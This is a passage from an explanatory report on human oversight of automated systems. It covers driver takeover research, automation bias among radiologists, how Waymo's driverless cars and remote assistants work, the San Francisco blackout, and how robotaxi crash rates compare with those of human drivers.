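Watching television is a serious breach of the rules, so the crash is weak evidence about what a conscientious supervisor would do, but it is better evidence about how a company can undermine supervision. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Cameras filmed the drivers, but managers rarely watched the recordings. The fleet had completed the route about 50,000 times with the software in control. This driver had done so 73 times, so she had plenty of chances to get used to the software handling it.

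Uber had also switched off the emergency braking Volvo had built into the car, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with its own system active. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but it suggests that a fairly ordinary braking system could have done the job Uber had left to a person.

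### How quickly drivers take over

The Tempe driver had to notice the danger herself. A Level 3 car is supposed to make this easier by alerting the driver to take over, so its safety depends partly on how long drivers take to respond.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured how long drivers took to resume control when there was no emergency. They put 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task, and asked them to take over at random intervals (The Engineer, *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*). The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which a car at that speed travels about 60 metres and 800 metres respectively. The slowest drivers may have seen no reason to hurry, so the result is better evidence of the range of behaviour a designer has to allow for than of how fast people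 can react.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing a task that occupied their eyes. Age had no consistent effect. The average across the studies was 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles.

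Liang and colleagues note that takeover times are skewed, with a sizeable minority of drivers needing much longer than the mean, so a car that allows only the average time would not give those drivers long enough. In a later presentation of the meta-analysis, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) add that collisions come from the outliers and that the analysis covered how fast people took over, not how well they then drove. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* reports that some drivers in another experiment tried to avoid a collision only by braking.

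Nearly all of the 129 studies also used simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average response time of only 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real cars. Drivers may respond faster when the danger is real, or when testing a car is their job.

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, a 2025 study, tested two real cars in situations that made them drift out of their lane. One car warned the driver to take over an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Very few of the drivers in the earlier experiments could have reacted that quickly, so a driver who relied on these warnings would usually have been too late.

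Drivers who supervise a Level 2 car often get no request to take over. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of such cars on ordinary roads. They excluded planned manoeuvres, such as turns and stops at red lights, and analysed the remaining 6,206 takeovers. In 65.6 percent of those that involved braking or steering, the driver had started to act before the system disengaged. Drivers were also more likely to take over when the car was approaching the vehicle ahead more aggressively than a model of human braking would predict. Both findings suggest that many of these drivers were paying attention and took over because they had seen a problem.

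The danger of a collision often grew briefly after drivers took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou compared the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) in the five seconds before and after. In 78.5 percent of cases, the lowest value came after the driver had taken over. When drivers braked, the average reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the handover. This doesn't mean that drivers made matters worse, because brakes take time to work and most gaps would have kept shrinking anyway, but a takeover does have to begin well before the last safe moment.

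The recordings came from cars fitted with a version of openpilot, a driver-assistance system. Users contributed many of them, and these users may be keener and better informed than most drivers. Every clip also starts from a takeover, so the data cannot show how often drivers should have taken over but didn't, which is the figure needed to settle whether they catch the system's mistakes.

### Doctors who work with AI

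Doctors usually have minutes to catch a machine's mistake, rather than the seconds a driver has, so lack of time is a less likely explanation when they miss one. They may instead miss it because of automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to a machine.

Dratsch and colleagues tested whether radiologists catch an AI system's mistakes in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and place each on a standard scale of how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting the category, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

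| Experience of radiologist | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the whole image and could have ignored the suggestion. Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group gave more wrong answers than right ones. The sample was small, with only five radiologists in that group, and nobody's health depended on the answers. The system's error rate of 12 in 40 was much higher than a clinic would tolerate. A more accurate system would mislead doctors less often, but if Bainbridge is right, they might be even less prepared for the errors that remained.

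Relying on a machine may also weaken the skill a supervisor needs. Budzyń and colleagues studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, and the researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

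This was one of the first signs of such a loss in ordinary practice, but the study was observational. Researchers did not randomly assign patients to examinations with or without AI, so the two groups may have differed. The centres also became much busier, performing 1,382 examinations in the later period, including 734 with AI. Tired or hurried doctors may have found fewer growths for that reason alone. Separating these explanations would require a randomised trial.

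A supervisor with particular weaknesses may still be worth having. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone estimated the overall effect of combining people with AI in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 measured effects. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

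Adding AI improved people's results when they were better than the AI at the task, but adding people usually made the results worse when the AI was better. In one experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. People who know a subject well seem to be better at judging when to trust the AI.

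This is a problem for those who want to keep a person in control, because a regulator would normally approve a machine for a task only once it was about as good as people at it. The supervisor then corrects some mistakes but introduces others by overruling the machine when it was right. Caution is warranted because the experiments had appeared by mid-2023, and so used older AI, and because an average counts every error equally. A supervisor who causes several harmless delays but prevents one death has still done a good job.

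The most encouraging evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to two kinds of breast screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, and then one radiologist read it, or two if the score was in the highest category. In both groups, only radiologists decided which women to call back for more tests.

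Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, an increase of 29 percent. The number of readings was 44 percent lower in the AI group, and false alarms hardly changed. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next and include those that screening missed. Gommers and colleagues reported in 2026 that the AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's test for being no worse than standard screening. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 percent in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the standard group, and specificity was the same in both.

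The trial took place in one part of Sweden, with one AI product and mostly experienced radiologists. It had no group in which AI worked alone, so it cannot show how many of the software's mistakes the radiologists caught or whether they improved on its answers. It does show that a person and a machine together can match or beat two people with much less work, which would be enough for most hospitals.

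### When supervision works

The radiologists in MASAI had several advantages over the driver in Tempe, most obviously time. Bainbridge thought that where a failure develops within seconds, designers should provide a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. If they can't, and the consequences would be unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. People can respond well to somewhat slower failures if they have rehearsed. Liang and colleagues found that drivers take over better when they have some time beyond what they need, but worse when they have too much, partly because they may take a very early request for a false alarm. The researchers propose that cars predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer, but this still needs testing.

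A supervisor also needs information that does not come from the machine. The staff who caught the false missile alarm in 1980 could compare separate warning systems, and a radiologist can look at the image. A remote assistant for a robotaxi depends on what the car's cameras send, and a doctor who reviews prescription renewals in Utah needs more than the software's recommendation. The mammogram experiment suggests that even good independent information is not enough if people stop looking once they see the machine's answer. Having them record their own judgement first might help, but it would take up some of the time that AI was meant to save.

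To keep operators in practice, Bainbridge suggested that they control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or train on a simulator. She noted that the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because people so rarely intervene in them. But the Polish doctors were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell, so if the fall was a real loss of skill, that much practice was not enough to prevent it.

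The driver in Tempe could take control at any moment by touching the brake or the wheel, so a lack of authority was not the problem. Authority matters more in a hospital or control room, where staff may have to justify each disagreement with the software. Vaccaro and colleagues' results imply that the authority to overrule a machine is most useful to people who are better than it at the task, so it makes sense to give that authority to specialists and to check afterwards whether their interventions helped.

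Alarms have to be rare enough for people to take each one seriously, but a system that stays silent to avoid annoying its supervisor can be worse than one that sounds too many. Uber's software didn't sound an alarm until a fifth of a second before impact. The MASAI trial handled the same trade-off by using the AI's score to decide which scans a second radiologist should read, so the extra attention went to the women most likely to have cancer.

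When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second employee back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed a camera system that alerted the driver and sent a report to a supervisor whenever the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. The NTSB said that the second employee and the monitoring began to address the failures of oversight.

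## How driverless cars work and how much remote human help they use

After the Tempe crash, Uber put more people and cameras in its test cars. Companies now run driverless taxis with no staff on board, so the software has to catch its own mistakes on the road. Remote staff help it from offices, some of them on another continent.

### One drive through the system

A Waymo taxi turning left at a busy junction must first detect what is around it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what each sensor contributes. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, captures the shape of the street in three dimensions. Cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights. Radar tracks speed and works in heavy rain, fog or dust that can obscure a camera's view. Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras. Waymo argues that cameras alone are not enough, though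 as Tesla's competitor it is not a neutral judge.

The car also finds its position by matching what its sensors detect against a detailed onboard map of the streets it serves. Waymo treats the map as one more input, since a street may have changed overnight. Because the map already shows the kerbs and lanes, the computer can use more of its processing power to handle a detour or a temporary stop sign.

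A neural network then combines the camera, lidar and radar data over time. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the network produces a list of objects, such as vehicles and pedestrians, and embeddings, which are strings of numbers that carry detail no engineer has labelled. Combining data over time is one way to track a pedestrian's movement, which Uber's software failed to do in Tempe.

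A second network, the "world decoder", uses this information to predict what other road users will do and to generate possible paths for the car. At the junction, it has to estimate whether the oncoming van will slow down and whether someone at the kerb is about to cross. The choice of path depends on these predictions, because the car can only use a gap in the traffic if the gap will still be there when it arrives.

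A driverless car sometimes has to understand what is happening in a scene as well as where objects are. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on a road whose other lanes are clear. A vision-language model, which interprets images using knowledge learned from text, can recognise the danger and prompt the car to turn around or take another route. Waymo trained its version using Google's Gemini. The model is too slow to control the car and is poor at spatial reasoning, so it only supplies hints to the faster networks.

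Before the car follows a planned path, a separate validation layer checks the path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks it if it would break a limit or risk a collision. The explicit list of objects helps here because the layer can measure the distance between the path and a pedestrian only if the software has represented the pedestrian as an object.

Engineers could skip most of these intermediate steps by using a pure "end-to-end" system, in which one network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a paper from Waymo, presents this approach as a way to avoid the complexity of traditional systems with separate modules. Vanhoucke, in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, describes a research model called EMMA that takes camera images, a command such as "turn left" and the car's recent motion, and returns the points the car should pass through.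 Waymo objects to using a pure version on the road because engineers would struggle to find out why it made a decision.

### What the software learns and what people fix

Waymo's cars learn most of their driving from data. Engineers first train large "teacher" models, which are too big to run in a vehicle, and use them to train smaller "student" models for the onboard computer. They also train the software in simulation, using rewards and penalties for its actions. The simulated traffic reacts when the car brakes or swerves, unlike traffic in a replay of a recorded drive. A Waymo simulator can start from a real drive and generate what the cameras and lidar would have detected during a new event, such as meeting a vehicle going the wrong way (Waymo, 2026).

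Another model, the "Critic", searches records of real drives for poor driving. Waymo generates better alternatives, retrains the software on them and tests the result in simulation before releasing it.

People decide where the service operates, which physical limits and traffic laws the validation layer enforces, and when a new version is ready. They also write some rules, such as treating a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop. But Waymo describes the validation layer as "AI-based", so a trained model may judge whether a path will break a fixed limit. Waymo doesn't report in either account how many paths the layer rejects or how many bad ones it misses, so an outsider cannot tell how much protection it adds.

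A Level 4 car also has to stop safely without help when something fails. Aurora designs its driverless trucks to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if remote staff do not reply. Interiano (2026) explained this in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*, a reply to Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who questioned seven companies about their remote staff. Waymo told Markey that its cars have duplicate computers and sensors, and that they pull over after a collision whether or not anyone confirms it. If a car loses contact with the staff, it can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to stop.

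### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere answers a question or suggests a path while the vehicle keeps control of steering and braking. In a recorded example that Waymo gave Markey, a car asked for help and a remote assistant suggested a route. The car waited because it had detected a cyclist who would soon be in the way. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, the assistant proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did.

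Other requests are simpler, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car or whether the seats are clean. Waymo's software sends each question to a pool of staff, and one of them deals with it, usually within seconds, then waits for a question from another car. The staff do not watch the cars between requests. May Mobility, a smaller company, has its staff approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. The person is in the loop for that decision, although the software can still reject or delay the manoeuvre if the road changes.

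A delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters when a remote worker is only telling a car whether a lane is closed, but it is far more dangerous in remote driving, where the worker controls the steering and brakes. If the video takes a quarter of a second to arrive and the command takes another quarter to return, a car at 30 mph travels nearly seven metres before it responds, not counting the person's reaction time. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the companies' replies, cites research suggesting that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

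The replies to Markey and his office's follow-up questions show how much practice varies.

| Company | Location of remote staff | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No, but a tool not yet used in service can move a stopped car at 2 mph | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not provided |
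| Zoox | United States | No | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100 to 140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas and Pennsylvania | No | Not provided |

Tesla told Markey that remote driving lets it move a stuck car without sending someone to the scene. But by September 2026, Tesla had reported five crashes with a remote operator in control, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which cites an analysis by the news site Electrek. In Austin in July 2025, an operator drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator hit a construction barrier at 9 mph. Two more crashes, in August, involved a parked SUV and a dumpster at about 1 mph or less.

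These crashes happened at low speed, and operators take over only when a car is already in a difficult position, so some minor collisions are likely. But Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take control, so it is unclear whether the five crashes came from fifty takeovers or fifty thousand.

### What Waymo told the Senate

Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines became a political issue at a Senate committee hearing on 4 February 2026. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, told senators that some of its remote assistants worked there, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). He said that they give guidance and that the car always does the driving. Futurism reported that he declined to say how many there were.

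Two weeks later, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove more than four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. About half of the assistants were in the Philippines. A specialist team based entirely in the United States handled collisions and dealt with the police.

Seventy assistants on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Even if they never took a break, that would be less than two minutes for each paid ride. A remote driver would be needed for the whole journey, so the staffing supports Waymo's claim that nobody is secretly driving the cars remotely. There was one assistant on duty for about every 43 cars, although some of those cars would have been charging or parked.

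The number of staff does not show how often the cars request help, and Waymo withheld that figure as a trade secret. It said the rate per mile had fallen and that the cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests before anyone answers. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, gave figures to CNBC in November 2023, shortly after a serious accident led it to suspend its service. It said its cars requested help every four to five miles and were receiving help 2 to 4 percent of the time.

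If Waymo's cars requested help as often as Cruise's did, four million miles a week would generate 800,000 to a million requests. Each of the 70 assistants on duty would get one roughly every 45 seconds. They could probably manage that if the software withdrew most of the requests before anyone answered, so a small staff doesn't rule out quite frequent requests. It would be more useful to know how often a person's answer changes what the car does. Markey asked for that as well, but none of the seven companies would disclose how often their staff intervene.

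His office also objected to the overseas staff, arguing that distance adds delay, that foreign law might not protect the data or the connection, and that people who influence cars on American roads should hold American driving licences. Waymo replied that its assistants in the Philippines hold Philippine licences, learn the road rules of the places they serve and retrain every six months. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice for remote assistance.

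A wrong answer from a remote assistant is a more serious risk than a slightly delayed one. An extra tenth of a second makes little difference when the assistant takes several seconds to answer, and the car brakes without waiting for advice. Waymo's software can reject a suggested path that crosses a cyclist it has detected. But when a car requests help identifying an object, it does so because its software cannot identify it confidently, so it may have no good way to check the reply. A federal investigation found that a Waymo car had passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. Better training or a second opinion would do more to prevent such errors than a faster connection.

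Markey's office also argued that several companies' vehicles depend on human help because they pull over if they lose contact with staff. The vehicles do need that help to finish some journeys, even if they can stop safely without it. Markey, a Democrat, has since asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to investigate, and said he is drafting legislation, according to his office. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reported that Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, has also criticised the use of staff in the Philippines.

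### The San Francisco power cut

Less than seven weeks before the hearing, many Waymo cars in San Francisco needed help at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Hundreds of traffic lights went dark. Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, as Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described.

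The cars were supposed to treat each dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo said they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But sometimes a car also asked an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Stanford CIS quotes Waymo as saying that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, which created a backlog and delayed some replies.

On an ordinary day, cars' requests for help are mostly unrelated, so a company can employ enough assistants for the average load, plus a margin. In a power cut, hundreds of cars send the same request within minutes. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 assistants could answer 140 a minute. If 700 requests arrived together, the last car would wait five minutes at its junction, while more cars joined the queue.

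Some of the waiting robotaxis were also blocking others, according to the commentary from Stanford CIS, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. That is difficult in a system that treats each car independently. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for one car whose software can't determine how to proceed, but a whole fleet stopping at once can close a street.

Mobile networks failed in the outage too. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility that hundreds of cars could stall after an earthquake or during a fire, when people would most need the roads. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

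Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the incident an "operational management failure". Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the incident showed the need to regulate remote assistance. The two views are compatible, because a regulator could require a company to show that it can handle a citywide surge before it puts a thousand cars on the streets.

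Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that a Waymo software update would give the cars more information about regional power cuts. That should reduce requests for remote help during the next power cut, but it is unclear how the fleet would cope if some other event left many cars needing help at the same time.

### Where driverless services run

By November 2026, Waymo had about 4,000 cars in 15 American cities, according to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There* (2026). Earlier that year, it had reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week (UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). The cars are concentrated in a few places. Bloomberg estimates that there are more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in Denver (cited in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, 2026).

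Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites a report that the company also wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. At February's ratio of assistants to cars, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 assistants on duty, or fewer if the cars need help less often.

Tesla's fleet is harder to count. The company told Markey that it had run a "fully autonomous" service in Austin since June 2025. But according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, the service began with 10 to 12 supervised cars, and a company monitor rode in each one. Tesla counts its driverless miles only from 22 January 2026. In August 2026, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported only that the Austin cars appeared to be running without monitors.

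By 18 October, Tesla had recorded 3.1 million driverless miles in Texas and Florida and had 739 active vehicles in Texas, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). A month later, Texas's register of automated vehicles listed 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymo vehicles, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Registered cars are not necessarily carrying passengers. In December, Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles without saying whether this included supervised driving, though the October figure suggests it probably did. All of Tesla's robotaxis in California still had safety drivers in October, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*.

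Zoox, which Amazon owns, was due to start charging for rides in Las Vegas in October 2026, after NHTSA granted an exemption for its purpose-built vehicles (Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026)). In San Francisco, it offered free rides to an invited group, while other people could travel only between its storefront and about a dozen chosen destinations.

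In China, Baidu's Apollo Go covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter of 2026, and by October it was operating or testing in 30 cities, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a report on the company's results. This distance is around 1.6 million miles a week, less than half of what Waymo was driving in February. Apollo Go ran fully driverless rides in Shenzhen and Dubai, and was testing in London and Hong Kong. The report gives no figures for fleet size or remote staff. Waymo told Markey that some Chinese companies use remote driving, but nobody outside Apollo Go can say how much human help its cars need without comparable figures from the company.

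Driverless freight is at an earlier stage. Aurora's remote staff support its trucks around the clock in 12-hour shifts, which is a long time to stay alert when requests for help may be rare.

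## Whether driverless cars crash less often than human drivers

Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times. Its fleet also grew, so the totals don't show whether the cars became more dangerous. A fair comparison with human drivers must use crashes per mile for both groups and count the same kinds of crash on similar roads.

### How researchers build the comparison

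Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, at first including those with only trivial damage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the example of a car that scrapes its underside as it turns into a parking lot. Few human drivers would report that to the police, so counting every reported contact would make robotaxis look worse than they are. In June 2025, NHTSA introduced a $1,000 damage threshold for some minor crashes but not others. Waymo (2025) stopped comparing property-damage crashes with those of human drivers because no data on human drivers are collected under the same rule.

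Waymo now focuses on crashes in which anyone reports an injury, an airbag inflates in any vehicle, or someone is seriously injured or killed. It counts injuries to people inside and outside its cars, and it includes crashes that other drivers caused. For serious injuries, it requests the police report and uses the officer's assessment, because the figures for human drivers also come from police reports.

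The human benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers, calculated from state records of crashes and miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers count only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis mainly use. They exclude freeways, where the company says it has driven too little for a comparison.

They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and collides with someone else's car has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles.

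NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. That means there are about 100 injury crashes for every 68 reported, so correcting for the missing ones raises the human benchmark by 47 percent. Waymo applies this correction only to its any-injury comparison, because nobody has a good estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported. The 32 percent is a national figure from several sources, and Waymo accepts that it may not fit each city.

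A taxi spends more time than most cars in busy districts, where people crash more often. Waymo's researchers therefore weight the human crash rate in each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Crashes are also more frequent late at night, but the researchers can't adjust for time of day because the states publish mileage only as annual averages.

Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, since police data on human drivers omit such vehicles too, but this rule may hide real harm. In October 2025 a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane near the Golden Gate Bridge, and an SUV driving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below (Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026)). The comparison would exclude that crash even if it covered freeways. The same kind of crash is left out for human drivers, but the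 omission would favour Waymo if its cars stop in dangerous places more often than people do.

### Waymo's results

Waymo's latest figures, which run to the end of June 2026, cover 271.3 million miles driven in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta with no human driver in the car.

| Outcome | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction |
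|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

Waymo also reports 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86 percent fewer with cyclists and 82 percent fewer with motorcyclists.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, used much the same method. It sorted crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers. According to Human Progress, Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections and 93 percent fewer involving a single vehicle. Kusano, who works for Waymo, also led an earlier study of 7.1 million miles, which found 80 percent fewer injury crashes. The reduction has stayed at around 80 percent while the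 mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

The 95 percent figure for serious crashes is based on very few crashes. Waymo says its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94.82 percent. Dividing 55 by 0.9482 gives 58 expected crashes, so Waymo's cars had three. Judging by the city figures, two were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix.

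With only three serious crashes, luck could have made a large difference. Statisticians usually model rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count for a given long-run average. If Waymo's cars averaged 8.8 serious crashes over this distance, they would have three or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time. If they averaged 0.6, they would have three or more only 2.5 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. Compared with the 58 expected crashes, that is a reduction of between 85 and 99 percent. One more crash would have lowered the estimated reduction from 95 to 93 percent.

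In earlier releases, Waymo reported 92 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers after 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94 percent fewer after 220 million. At the current benchmark rate, both figures imply about three serious crashes. The improvement therefore probably means that the cars had no new serious crashes in the first half of 2026. That is a good record, but the period is too short to show that the software got better.

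Chance affects the injury figure much less. Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes, a reduction of 82.12 percent, which implies 1,024 expected crashes and 183 observed. The same method gives an interval of 79 to 85 percent for the reduction. The correction for unreported injuries matters more than chance. Without it, the expected number would fall to about 696 and the reduction to 74 percent, so Waymo's cars would still have had about a quarter as many injury crashes as human drivers.

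### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, and says it has not driven far enough to make one. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated for RAND how many miles would be enough, using the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

They began with a fleet that has killed nobody. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers could still go a long way without a death by luck, but the chance of this shrinks with every mile. It drops to 5 percent at the distance *n* given by:

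*n* = ln(1 − 0.95) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

If a fleet drove this far without a death, we could say with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock assumed no deaths to find the shortest distance that could be enough, though they did not expect any real fleet to achieve this. Each death increases the distance required. Their formula for a fleet that has had some deaths gives the following results.

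| Deaths so far | Miles needed for the same claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

The paper's figures in the billions of miles are quoted more often, but they are for harder questions. A fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles for its death rate to be estimated to within 20 percent. If its true death rate were 20 percent lower than that of human drivers, it would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show that it was safer, or 11 billion for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The distances are so long because a 20 percent difference is small and deaths are rare. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that estimates of this kind use a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes. A much safer fleet could be shown to be safer in fewer miles. If its death rate were a fifth of the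 human rate, it would have a better than 90 percent chance of driving 711 million miles with three deaths or fewer.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum, but its cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, the human driver of a Tesla caused a pile-up in San Francisco in which an empty Waymo was hit and a 27-year-old man died, according to Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026). That September, a motorcyclist in Arizona ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot, and the collision threw him into the path of another car. A pedestrian died in a crash involving a Waymo in Dallas in August 2026, after the period the latest figures cover. The Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of these crashes.

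Two people died over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, compared with about three expected at the national rate. The Poisson interval around two deaths runs from 0.2 to 7.2, so Waymo's true death rate could be anywhere from less than a tenth of the human rate to more than double it. The comparison is also rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads, and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes.

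Waymo's cars have apparently caused no deaths, but that zero cannot fairly be compared with the human figure of 1.09, which includes every death regardless of blame. The 95 percent reduction in serious crashes does not settle the question either, because only a few of the 58 expected crashes would have been fatal and almost all of the reduction concerns injuries.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is indirect and depends on how accurately Waymo modelled the crashes and its own cars.

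### Objections to the comparison

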